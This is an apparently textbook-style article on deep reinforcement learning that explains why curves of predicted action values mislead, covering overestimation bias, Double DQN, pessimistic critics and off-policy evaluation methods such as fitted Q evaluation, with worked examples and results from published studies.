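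$$\sigma^2 \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \gamma^{2m}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a long chain, the sum approaches 50, so the prediction's standard deviation is about seven times that of a single fitting error. To reduce this error, they averaged the predictions of several recent networks when computing the learning targets. The smooth curves of 2013 are therefore an experimental finding about the networks used then, and the inequality only partly explains them.

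### The corridor again

In the corridor example from the previous section, one update reversed the order of the two actions in cell 10, and the return fell from 1 to 0. No prediction changed by more than 0.01, so by the inequality, the highest value in that cell could change by at most 0.01. It stayed at 0.80.

The recovery is almost as hard to see on the curve. The return goes back to 1 once training has lowered the predicted value of moving left below that of moving right, which is 0.795 after the bad update. If the value of moving right has not changed since then, the highest value in cell 10 is now 0.795, a change of only 0.005.

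Cell 10 also has little effect on the average. Suppose that moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. A random policy then takes 90 steps on average to reach cell 10. After that, it never returns to cells 1 to 9, because moving left in cell 10 ends the episode. It spends an average of about 1.8 steps in cell 10 and 8.2 in the cells beyond, so an average episode lasts 100 steps. If the saved states have the same mix, about 2% of them are cell 10. Even if the network's highest value for cell 10 dropped from 0.80 to 0 at once, this would directly lower the curve by only about 0.015.

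The curve of estimated action values is smooth partly because the event that sharply lowers the return barely changes the estimates. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the policy is stable.

Real training runs show similar drops in the return. Anschel and colleagues trained DQN on Breakout seven times and tested it every million frames. The average score occasionally fell suddenly but had usually recovered by the next test. They suspected that small errors in the predictions had changed which action looked best, but they did not test this directly.

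The states a random policy visits are also unrepresentative in real games. In the 2013 results, random play scored 1.2 on Breakout and DQN scored 168. The saved screens must therefore show nearly intact walls, while a trained agent spends much of its time on screens that random play never reaches. Its skill on those screens affects the saved states' true values only through distant rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 decisions away is discounted to less than 1% of its size. An agent could therefore get much worse at clearing the last bricks while the curve hardly changed.

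Researchers can get some warning of flips from the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest predicted values in a state. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* measures this gap on a batch of stored states each time the target network changes, and divides it by the average action value so that games are comparable. In cell 10 the gap was 0.01 on a value of about 0.80, so a change of little more than 1% could reverse the choice. But the gap is also small in states where the choice makes no difference, so a small average gap doesn't mean the return is about to fall.

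### What the curve can show

The predicted-value curve is better suited to monitoring the learning process than to scoring the policy. It costs almost nothing to compute, and it can reveal several problems:

- Divergence. If the predictions for the saved states grow without limit, the curve does too, and no test episodes are needed to notice it.
- Impossible values. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true action value can exceed $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. A higher prediction must be wrong, whatever the policy does.
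- Stalled learning. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from except its own predictions, so its curve typically settles near zero. A curve that levels off at a higher value is ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped improving or may already play as well as it can.

A curve of estimated action values can reveal impossible values that a single check at the end of training could miss. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They recorded the largest absolute prediction and called any value above 100 soft divergence. This happened in 61% of the runs that used Q-learning without a target network. Predictions often passed a million and then returned to below 100, and they did not grow without limit in any run.

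Runs with impossible values also tended to score badly. In some, though, predictions reached around 1,000 and the agent still played reasonably well, presumably because the order of the actions was roughly right. A curve above 100 therefore proves that the predictions are wrong, but not that the policy is bad.

These results are a reason for caution about the 2013 report of no divergence. The 2013 agents had no target network, and in the 2018 experiments soft divergence occurred in 94% of runs without one when the learning targets looked one step ahead, as DQN's do. That rate doesn't apply directly to the 2013 agents, because the experiments used different optimisers and many of the 2018 runs replayed surprising transitions more often, which made soft divergence more common. An average can also hide extreme predictions in a few states, so researchers who want to detect impossible values should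 plot the largest prediction alongside the average.

A fall in the curve can also be informative when an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded data. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tracks the average predicted value of the recorded actions, using a method that deliberately keeps its estimates low. On simulated robot tasks, this average rose and then fell during training, which the paper treats as a sign of overfitting. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights, reduced the fall.

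## When does a rising action-value curve mislead?

A curve of predicted action values can rise because the agent is improving or because the predictions are drifting above the discounted return the agent can actually collect, an error called overestimation. Q-learning is prone to overestimation because it turns random prediction errors into an upward bias, which can build up as smoothly as real progress.

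### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and each prediction is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each prediction is correct on average. The higher of the two predictions is −1 only if both errors are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is +1. Its average is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, although both actions are worth 0.

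The same thing happens with any errors that average zero. Let $a^*$ be the truly best action in state $s$. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for $a^*$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a^*)\right] = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

The two sides are equal only if no other action ever gets a higher estimate than $a^*$.

In their paper on Double DQN, the refinement of DQN mentioned earlier, van Hasselt and colleagues proved how large the bias is in two cases. Both concern a state in which all $m$ actions have the same true value $V^*(s)$. In one case, the errors of the $m$ estimates add up to zero, and the average of their squares is some number $C$ above zero. With at least two actions, it follows that

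$$\max_a Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

To prove this bound, let $M$ be the largest error. Because the errors add up to zero, at most $m-1$ of them are positive, so the positive errors sum to at most $(m-1)M$ and their squares to at most $(m-1)M^2$. The negative errors have the same total size, so their squares sum to at most $(m-1)^2M^2$. All the squares together sum to $mC$, so $mC \le m(m-1)M^2$, which gives the bound.

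With four actions and a typical error of 0.1 ($C = 0.01$), the highest estimate must be at least 0.058 too high. That minimum occurs when three estimates are 0.058 too high and one is 0.173 too low. The proof does not assume random or independent errors. If the estimates are right on average but not all exact, the highest one is too high.

The bound gets smaller as the number of actions grows, but only because it describes the most favourable arrangement of errors. The typical bias grows. In the other case that van Hasselt and colleagues worked out, the errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The largest of $m$ such numbers drawn between 0 and 1 averages $m/(m+1)$, and stretching the range to run from −1 to 1 gives an average bias of

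$$\frac{2m}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The seven games that Mnih and colleagues used in 2013 had between 4 and 18 valid actions. The formula gives a bias of 0.6 for 4 actions and 0.89 for 18.

The bias arises mostly in states where the actions have similar true values. With two actions, the same kind of errors and a gap of $g$ between the true values, the average bias is $(2-g)^3/24$. It is 0.33 when the actions are equally good, 0.04 when the gap is 1, and zero once the gap reaches 2, because the errors are then too small to reverse the order of the actions.

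Action values can be overestimated even when the environment isn't random and the network is large enough. Van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial to exact true values for each of ten equally good actions, using slightly different sample points for each action. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sample point but was less accurate between them, so the overestimation was larger.

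### How the bias builds up

An agent bootstraps when it learns partly from its own predictions. DQN's learning target for one state contains the highest action value predicted for the next state, so any bias in that prediction carries over to the target, and taking the maximum adds more bias.

Suppose that taking the maximum adds a bias $b$ at every step, and let $B$ be the bias that an action value ends up with. Then $B = \gamma(B + b)$, which gives

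$$B = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, $B$ is 99 times $b$. The next table applies this to errors between −1 and 1, for chains of different lengths.

| Bootstrapping steps before the episode ends | Bias with 4 actions | Bias with 18 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 38 | 56 |
| no end | 59 | 89 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast for any game. They come from assuming that all actions are equally good in every state and that new errors of the same size appear at every step. In a real network, one action is often clearly better, and further training corrects some of the errors. Still, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, no true value can exceed 100, so a bias of 89 would be larger than almost any real difference between policies.

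The bias builds up over many updates, because each round of learning passes it back by about one step. A predicted-value curve can therefore climb steadily for a long time while the policy stays the same.

### DQN's predictions against its returns

In the six-seed Atari experiment from the previous section, van Hasselt and colleagues plotted the average value that DQN and Double DQN predicted for the states they visited during test phases. After training, they ran the best policy from each run and computed its actual discounted return from each state it visited. If the predictions were unbiased, their curve would end at the average of these returns.

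DQN's value estimates consistently ended well above the returns its policy actually earned. Van Hasselt and colleagues found overestimation in all 49 games they tested, to widely varying degrees. It was most extreme on Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where they plotted the estimates on a logarithmic scale. On both games, the agent's score fell as the estimates shot up, so someone watching only the estimates would have thought the agent was improving rapidly while it was getting worse.

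An action-value curve can also move because the agent visits different states. Suppose the network correctly predicts a value of 10 for early screens of a game and 4 for late ones. An agent that never gets past the early screens has an average of 10. If it learns to survive and spends half its time on late screens, the average falls to 7, even though no prediction has changed and the agent plays better. Likewise, the average can rise because an agent starts dying earlier. Van Hasselt and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing estimates with returns at the end of training, since both come from the states that the trained policy visits.

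### Double DQN and its effect on scores

The bias arises because the same errors influence both which action looks best and how good it looks. Double DQN separates the two steps. The main network, with weights $\theta$, picks the action, and the target network, with the older weights $\theta^-$, supplies its value:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\!\left(s',\ \arg\max_{a} Q(s',a;\theta);\ \theta^-\right)$$

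In the example of two worthless actions, the bias would disappear if the chosen action's value came from a second, independent set of errors, because that value would be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target network is only partly independent of the main network because it is a copy of it. Right after each copy, the two networks are identical and Double DQN is the same as DQN.

By the end of training, Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the returns its policies obtained, and its learning was more stable on Asterix and Wizard of Wor. To compare scores across games, van Hasselt and colleagues rescaled them so that random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%.

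| Test on 49 games | Summary | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes from the start of the game | median | 93.5% | 114.7% | not reported |
| | mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | not reported |
| Up to 30 minutes from positions in a human's game | median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| | mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The DQN and Double DQN columns compare algorithms that differ only in the learning target and share settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN. This comparison is good evidence that overestimation was harming DQN, though it isn't perfectly controlled because the DQN scores come from earlier publications. The retuned Double DQN also explored less and updated its target network less often, so its further gains don't cleanly measure the effect of overestimation.

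The improvement also varied widely between games. In the five-minute test, the score rose from 6,012 to 15,150 on Asterix and from 18,257 to 48,377 on Road Runner, but fell from 8,309 to 4,139 on Centipede. On Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated the action values.

Double DQN reduced overestimation but did not remove it. *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that Double DQN, trained on 57 Atari games with five seeds each, still overestimated action values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Training two sets of action values, each supplying learning targets for the other, reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised the average score in 47.

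Making the two sets more independent did not always help, and the variant with the least overestimation did not score best. With two entirely separate networks, the predictions were often too low, and the overall improvement over Double DQN was 23%, compared with 31% when the two sets shared most of a network. (Both figures use the interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the scores.) Giving each separate network its own replay memory lowered the predictions further and substantially reduced the scores.

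### Predictions that soar and come back

Predictions can also grow without any maximum. In their 2018 paper on divergence, van Hasselt and colleagues explain this with an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997. A model with a single weight $w$ predicts a value of $w$ for one state and $2w$ for the state that follows it. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. If training updates only the first state, each update moves its prediction towards $\gamma \cdot 2w$ and changes the weight by

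$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(2\gamma - 1)\,w$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight grows by 9.8% per update. After 100 updates, it is more than 11,000 times its starting value. This curve would be perfectly smooth, and it would rise although nothing in the environment was worth anything. If training also updated the second state as often as the agent visits it, the weight would shrink to 0. The danger therefore comes from training on a mix of states that differs from the mix the policy meets, which is what a replay memory provides.

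When van Hasselt and colleagues added one more adjustable parameter to the model, its predictions rose sharply and then settled at the correct value. Predictions in the Atari runs in the previous section also rose sharply before recovering.

On Atari, 61% of runs without a target network made impossible predictions, compared with 33% when the target network picked the action and the main network supplied its value. This suggests that overestimation and this kind of growth make each other worse. The share fell from 94% with learning targets that looked one step ahead to 21% with targets that added up ten real rewards before relying on a prediction.

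Runs with impossible action values usually scored badly, but this pattern did not hold across network sizes. Without a target network, 53% of runs with small networks and 67% of runs with larger ones had impossible values, yet the best-performing runs used the larger networks. Choosing a network size by how plausible its predictions were would therefore have favored the weaker agent.

More recent algorithms have the same problem when they make many updates on little data. In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 random steps on a simple simulated task, then gave a SAC agent 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before continuing normal training. More updates led to larger predicted values and lower returns afterwards. They also trained SAC on a running humanoid with 32 updates per step, using five seeds, and the predictions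 diverged at arbitrary times during training. The predictions were far off even for actions in the training data. SAC's safeguard against overestimation, described below, did not prevent this.

### Critics that match their targets but not the truth

In algorithms such as PPO, the critic estimates the value of a state and does not choose actions, so it has no maximum over actions to cause bias, but its estimates can still be poor. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, trained agents to control the simulated walker Walker2d and tested their critics on data held out from training. The critics matched their learning targets with a small, stable error, but their estimates were off by about 50% compared with the true values.

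Both findings can hold because the learning targets contain the critic's own earlier predictions. A critic can match such a target closely while repeating an earlier mistake, so a low training loss is not evidence that a curve of predicted values is accurate.

A critic this inaccurate can still help an agent learn, even if its estimates aren't accurate enough to serve as a score. PPO uses the critic to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected, and Ilyas and colleagues report that agents without any such baseline received almost ten times less reward.

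Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a different error when they used PPO to train a language model on mathematics problems. The model receives a reward only at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They measured the true value of a half-finished answer by having the model complete it many times and counting how often it succeeded. This success rate often changed sharply from one reasoning step to the next, for example after a mistake, while the critic's prediction barely moved and sometimes moved in the opposite direction.

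Part of their explanation is algebraic. Every position in an answer has the same learning target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction over the answer, then the critic's loss, which is the average squared gap between prediction and target, splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{mean}_t\left[(v_t - R)^2\right] = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

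The last term is the variance of the predictions within one answer, so training pushes them together. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the true values would still give the lowest average loss, because answers that share a beginning can end differently. The formula alone therefore doesn't prove that critics must be flat. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions produce nearly identical updates. When they trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer, its error fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at three points along the answers.

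Li and colleagues found that during ordinary PPO training, the critic got better at telling good answers from bad ones while its predictions varied less and less within each answer. Its average prediction over many states could therefore rise along with the success rate even as the critic became less useful for judging individual steps.

### Measurements on agents from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements have found both overestimates and underestimates. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined TD-MPC2, which learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. They compared its predictions with the average discounted return over 100 episodes, using three seeds. The error was 15% on a hopping robot with 4 control inputs, 231% on a trotting dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61.

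Lin and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between two policies. The planner collects the data, but the critic estimates the value of a separate policy network, which would act differently. The agent rarely tries the actions that the critic overrates, so those errors go uncorrected. Planning also makes the agent less dependent on the critic, which Lin and colleagues say is why TD-MPC2 performs well on some tasks despite the critic's errors.

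In *Dream-MPC* (2026), by contrast, TD-MPC2 underestimated its values on a running-dog task. When the agent trained without its planner, it predicted nearly the same value for every episode. With the planner, its predictions were still too low, but the errors were much smaller. The two results are hard to reconcile because the tasks differ, and because the sign of the error can depend on which policy's returns the predictions are compared with. Lin and colleagues used the returns of the policy network acting alone, which generally scores lower than the planner.

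Overestimation also persists in other kinds of agents. *QSIM* (2026) reports that QMIX, which trains a team of agents with one joint action value, made predictions that rose increasingly far above the discounted returns during training on StarCraft battles. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports the same problem on real robot arms that learn with help from a human operator. In the robots' clumsier stretches of episodes that eventually succeeded with the operator's help, the critic's estimates were too high on all five tasks, by 0.019 for picking up an object and up to 0.114 for inserting a part. On the insertion task, the predicted values used as learning targets rose rapidly during training. Because the operator's help raised the returns in those episodes, the true values of the robots' own policies may have been even lower.

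### Critics built to be pessimistic

In algorithms with continuous actions, the actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this leads to overestimated action values under fairly mild conditions. They also measured the overestimation in DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, on two simulated robots. The critic's average value estimate over 10,000 states was clearly above the average discounted return over 1,000 episodes.

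Double DQN's remedy barely helped, because the policy in these algorithms changes so slowly that the main and target networks are nearly the same. For TD3, they therefore trained two critics and used the lower of the two estimates in the learning target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action that the actor chooses in the next state. If the two critics had independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the lower estimate would be too low by 1/3 on average, which is the result of the earlier formula with the sign reversed. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates spread less than overestimates do. SAC uses the same method. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) reports that SAC could learn hard tasks with a single critic, but that two made training much faster.

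Too much pessimism can also harm an agent. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, shrank SAC's actor to as little as 1% of its usual number of weights. The small actors scored worse, and their critics predicted lower values. Replacing the lower of the two estimates with the average or the higher one raised the predictions, and the scores often recovered. On one hopping task, a small actor then scored higher than the full-size actor with the usual critics.

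Lower predictions for a small actor don't by themselves prove underestimation, because a worse policy actually earns less. Raising the estimates improved the scores, which is better evidence of underestimation. Higher predictions came with better policies in these experiments, but with worse ones on Asterix and Wizard of Wor.

### Why the curve cannot rank algorithms

Even if the predictions of two agents were equally accurate, they could be on different scales. Several common design choices change the scale:

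- The discount factor. An agent that earns a reward of 1 every ten decisions on average has an action value of about 2 with a discount factor of 0.95, about 10 with 0.99 and about 100 with 0.999. The policy is the same in all three cases.
- Clipped rewards. Suppose one agent shoots 20 small enemies worth 10 points each and another shoots 10 large ones worth 50. The second agent scores 500 points to the first one's 200. If every reward counts as 1 during training, though, the first agent collects twice as much.
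- Bonuses inside the value. SAC adds a bonus for keeping its actions varied, and its critic's predictions include this bonus. With a discount factor of 0.99, an average bonus of 0.1 per step adds about 10 to the predicted value and nothing to the score.
- The way the critic forms its learning target. TD3 and SAC take the lower of two estimates, while DQN takes the highest of many. Two agents with the same policy could therefore have very different curves.

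Small changes to one algorithm can also make action-value curves misleading. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* compares DQN with IB-DQN, a variant that shares value between the actions in a state. IB-DQN overestimated less in every game and had much smaller action values, so ranking the agents by action value would favour DQN even though IB-DQN's predictions were more accurate.

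The choice of states can also make the curves misleading. States saved from random play miss most of the later game, as in the Breakout example, so two algorithms that differ only in later play could have almost identical curves. Averaging over the states each agent visits includes later play, but then the two agents are evaluated on different states.

Using the same discount factor, rewards and states for both agents would remove some of these differences. The bias would remain, because it depends on the number of actions, the size of the errors and how each algorithm forms its targets. It would also differ between seeds of the same algorithm. Researchers therefore need test scores to tell which agent is better.

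### When the bias is harmless, and how to measure it

Overestimation does not always lead to bad decisions. If the network overestimates every action value in a state by the same amount, the ranking of the actions stays the same. Suppose two actions are truly worth 5.0 and 4.8, and the network overestimates both by 10. It predicts 15.0 and 14.8, so the better action still ranks first. If it overestimates only the worse action, by 0.3, it predicts 5.0 and 5.1, and the worse action ranks first. The average bias is 10 in the harmless case and 0.15 in the harmful one.

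*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) treats the spread of the bias in estimated action values as no less important than its average. Its algorithm, REDQ, and the SAC variant it is compared with both make 20 updates per step of experience. The SAC variant's average bias fluctuated during training, and its bias varied widely between states and actions. REDQ's bias was nearly uniform for most of training.

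A perfectly uniform bias is unlikely in practice, partly because episodes end. When an action ends the episode, its learning target is just the reward, with no bias from a next state. The target for any other action includes the estimated value of the next state, along with any bias in that estimate. An agent with inflated values may therefore keep playing when ending the episode would earn more.

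Optimism can sometimes help by encouraging an agent to try unfamiliar actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues distinguish this from overestimation in Q-learning, which appears after updates and doesn't reflect how little the agent knows about an action. The results in *Deep Double Q-learning* are mixed, since scores rose with some reductions in bias and fell with others.

The gap between prediction and return is also a useful diagnostic in its own right, and researchers can measure it during ordinary test episodes:

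1. Let the frozen policy play, and record the predicted value of each action it takes.
2. From each step, add up the rewards that followed, with the same discounting and clipping as in training.
3. Subtract this return from the prediction.
4. Plot the average gap and its standard deviation at every checkpoint, next to the score.

Some details can distort the comparison between predicted values and actual returns. If the test policy takes random actions 5% of the time, it earns less than the greedy policy whose value the network predicts, so part of the gap is not an error. When a time limit cuts an episode short, the returns near the end are too low because they leave out the rewards that would have followed. With SAC, the returns must also include the entropy bonus for varied actions.

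Plotting both quantities makes a rising curve much easier to interpret.

| Predicted values | Discounted returns | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rise | rise by a similar amount | the agent is improving |
| rise | stay level or fall | overestimation is growing |
| stay level | rise | the critic is pessimistic or slow to learn |
| fall | rise | earlier overestimates are shrinking |

A rough check is also possible using only the score. Hussing and colleagues point out that on tasks with 1,000 steps, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the average action value should be about 10% of the undiscounted return, so an agent that scores 600 should predict values of around 60. The full measurement requires episodes played by the policy under test, so it can't be used when running the agent is too dangerous or expensive.

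## Can estimated values rank agents that cannot be run?

Test episodes are quick and easy to run in a video game, but on a real robot someone may have to reset the scene after every attempt, and a hospital cannot try out hundreds of treatment policies on patients. Researchers in these fields often have only a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a policy's return from data that other policies collected.

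The problem is pressing in offline reinforcement learning, which trains agents on previously collected data. Results depend heavily on the hyperparameters, so researchers train many candidates and then have to choose between them without running them. Estimated values can be too high or too low and still serve this purpose, as long as they put the candidates in roughly the right order.

### Averaging the agent's own action values

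The simplest method uses the critic that the agent learned during training.

1. Take the first state of every recorded episode.
2. Compute the action that the trained policy would choose there.
3. Read off the critic's value for that state and action.
4. Average these values over all $N$ first states:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q\!\left(s_0^{(i)},\, \pi(s_0^{(i)})\right)$$

Starting states are the natural choice because the value of a starting state is the expected discounted return of a whole episode. The method needs no further training, but the critic's estimates are unreliable for this policy because training pushed the policy towards actions that the same critic overrates. An agent that can act in its environment corrects such errors by trying the actions, as in cell 10 of the corridor, but an agent trained on a fixed dataset cannot.

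### Training a separate value function for a frozen policy

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new value function for one policy, which stays frozen throughout.

1. Draw a random batch of recorded transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, ideally from episodes that played no part in training the policy.
2. For each one, compute the action $\pi(s')$ that the frozen policy would choose in the next state. Nobody carries this action out.
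3. Compute the learning target $y = r + \gamma\, \bar Q(s', \pi(s'))$, where $\bar Q$ is the new network's target network.
4. Adjust the new network to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $y$, and repeat many times.
5. Average the new network's values over the starting states, as before.

The target is the same as DQN's, except that it uses the value of the frozen policy's action instead of the highest action value. This removes the bias from maximising. In the earlier example of two worthless actions, a frozen policy would pick the same action whatever the new network's errors are, so the estimate would average 0 instead of 0.5.

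Held-out data matter for a similar reason. If lucky rewards followed an action in the training data, the policy may have learned to prefer it, and FQE fitted to the same data would overestimate that action's value.

FQE can still be badly wrong about actions missing from the data. Suppose the recorded data for the 20-cell corridor come from an agent that always moves right, and a candidate policy moves left in cell 10, so it always earns 0. The learning target for cell 9 uses the value of moving left in cell 10. No recorded transition contains that move, so the network's estimate of its value is a guess. If the guess is 0.79 and the discount factor is 0.99, FQE passes it back to cell 1 as $0.99^{9} \times 0.79 \approx 0.72$. A policy that always moves right has a true value of $0.99^{18} \approx 0.83$, which FQE can estimate well because the data contain every step it takes. If the guess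 were above 0.91, FQE would rank the worthless policy first, and more data from the same agent would not help.

### How well the two methods rank policies

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two methods on ten simulated tasks, some of which involved controlling a humanoid body from camera images. They trained 256 policies per task, using three algorithms and different hyperparameters. Behaviour cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions. Critic-regularised regression (CRR) also imitates them but favours those with high estimated values. D4PG seeks the actions with the highest estimated values, without being held to the recorded ones. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its actual value.

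The rankings were judged by Spearman's rank correlation and regret@k. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the estimates put the policies in exactly the right order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Regret@k measures the loss from relying on the estimates, as the gap in true value between the best policy in the whole set and the best of the $k$ policies with the highest estimates.

The agents' own critics overestimated on every task. On the humanoid tasks, they gave D4PG's policies the highest values, though those policies performed worst. FQE reduced the overestimation considerably and ranked policies better, even though Paine and colleagues fitted it to the same data used to train the policies. Among BC policies, and among CRR policies, FQE's rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation stayed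 low.

FQE could rank the policies of one cautious algorithm, but on the humanoid tasks it could not reliably rank policies from all three algorithms together, because it still overestimated the policies of the algorithm that strayed furthest from the data.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) tested FQE under good and bad conditions. In the first group of nine tasks, the data came from the whole course of training several agents, and the candidates were trained on the same data. The second group included narrower data, such as recordings of a single expert or of random actions, and candidates from separate training runs. The median rank correlation between standard FQE's estimates and the true values, which were measured over at least 1,000 episodes per policy, was 0.70 in the first group and 0.21 in the second.

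The next table shows five tasks from the first group. Regret ranges from 0, when the shortlist contains the best policy, to 1, when it contains nothing better than the worst. Distributional FQE predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average.

| Task | Rank correlation, standard FQE | Rank correlation, distributional FQE | Regret@5, standard FQE | Regret@5, distributional FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
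| Walker, walking | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Finger, turning an object | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fish, swimming | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Humanoid, running | −0.02 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Arm, inserting a peg | −0.48 | −0.23 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Median of all nine tasks | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Standard and distributional FQE both worked almost perfectly on the walker and failed on the peg. Where distributional FQE failed, it severely overestimated poor policies. On the running humanoid, none of the five policies shortlisted using standard FQE was much better than the worst candidate, while distributional FQE did far better. The choice of evaluator therefore matters a great deal, and no test score is available to guide it. Paine and colleagues call the choice of FQE's own hyperparameters an open problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive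 Critic Representations* (2026) tries 24 configurations of FQE and selects different ones for different environments.

In the second group, choosing the policy with the highest FQE estimate gave a regret of 0.24 on the median task. On one dataset of an expert robot hand moving a ball, the regret was 1.00, meaning FQE had picked the worst policy. Most of these tasks had only 11 candidates, and the individual correlations have standard deviations of around 0.3, so the drop in the median is better evidence than the result on any single task.

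Other methods were not reliably better. Fu and colleagues also ran the policies inside models of the environment learned from the data. The best model reached a median rank correlation of 0.90 in the first group but −0.33 on inserting a ball, where standard FQE reached 0.70. Importance sampling, which reweights recorded episodes by how likely the new policy is to take the same actions, had a median of −0.17 in the first group and 0.23 in the second.

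### Why a small Bellman error is not enough

One might hope to pick the most trustworthy value function by checking how well it satisfies the Bellman equation on the recorded data. For a policy $\pi$, the Bellman error is the gap between the two sides:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this is a poor guide to accuracy. Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the value error, the amount by which the prediction differs from the true value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, so substituting $Q = Q^{\pi} + \Delta$ leaves

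$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(s',\pi(s'))\right]$$

Value errors in successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error if they have the same sign. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a value function that is too high by 1 everywhere has a Bellman error of only 0.01. One that is randomly too high or too low by 1 has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although its predictions are just as far from the truth. A function that is too high by 100 everywhere also has a Bellman error of 1. Overestimation tends to have the same sign in neighbouring states, so the Bellman error can be small even when the overestimation is large.

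Missing data make the problem worse. In the corridor example, FQE's predictions for the worthless policy satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every recorded transition, but the predicted value of cell 1 is 0.72 too high.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether a low Bellman error means accurate value estimates, using five simulated robots. They evaluated expert policies using data from increasingly noisy versions of those policies, and compared fitted Q evaluation (FQE) with a method that directly minimises the Bellman error. On the humanoid with the noisiest data, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its estimates were off by 63% of the average true value. FQE had a Bellman error of 484, and its estimates were off by 10%. FQE was more accurate on all 25 noisy datasets. FQE's training loss was no better a guide to accuracy than the Bellman error.

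The Bellman error did track the value error among functions trained by the same algorithm on the policy's own data, but collecting that data requires running the policy. Even a perfect measure of the critic's accuracy would not rank policies, because the exact value function of a terrible policy has a Bellman error of zero.

### Checks against real robots

In *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019) ranked 15 models that control a real robot arm picking objects out of a bin. The models' true success rates, measured over 714 episodes, ranged from 17% to 91%. They scored each model on 4,000 recorded grasping attempts by taking its average action value over the steps of successful attempts and subtracting its average over all steps, which cancels out any constant overestimate. The score's rank correlation with real success was 0.94.

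The temporal-difference error is a version of the Bellman error computed from single recorded transitions. Its correlation with success was 0.48 on the real robot and −0.51 on simulated grasping of new objects. A measure whose correlation with success changes sign between settings cannot be used to select policies.

The 0.94 comes from only 15 models, and their success rates differ widely, which makes them easier to rank than close competitors. The score also works only on tasks that end in clear success or failure. In the simulated comparison by Paine and colleagues, a similar score ranked policies worse than FQE's starting-state average on nearly all tasks.

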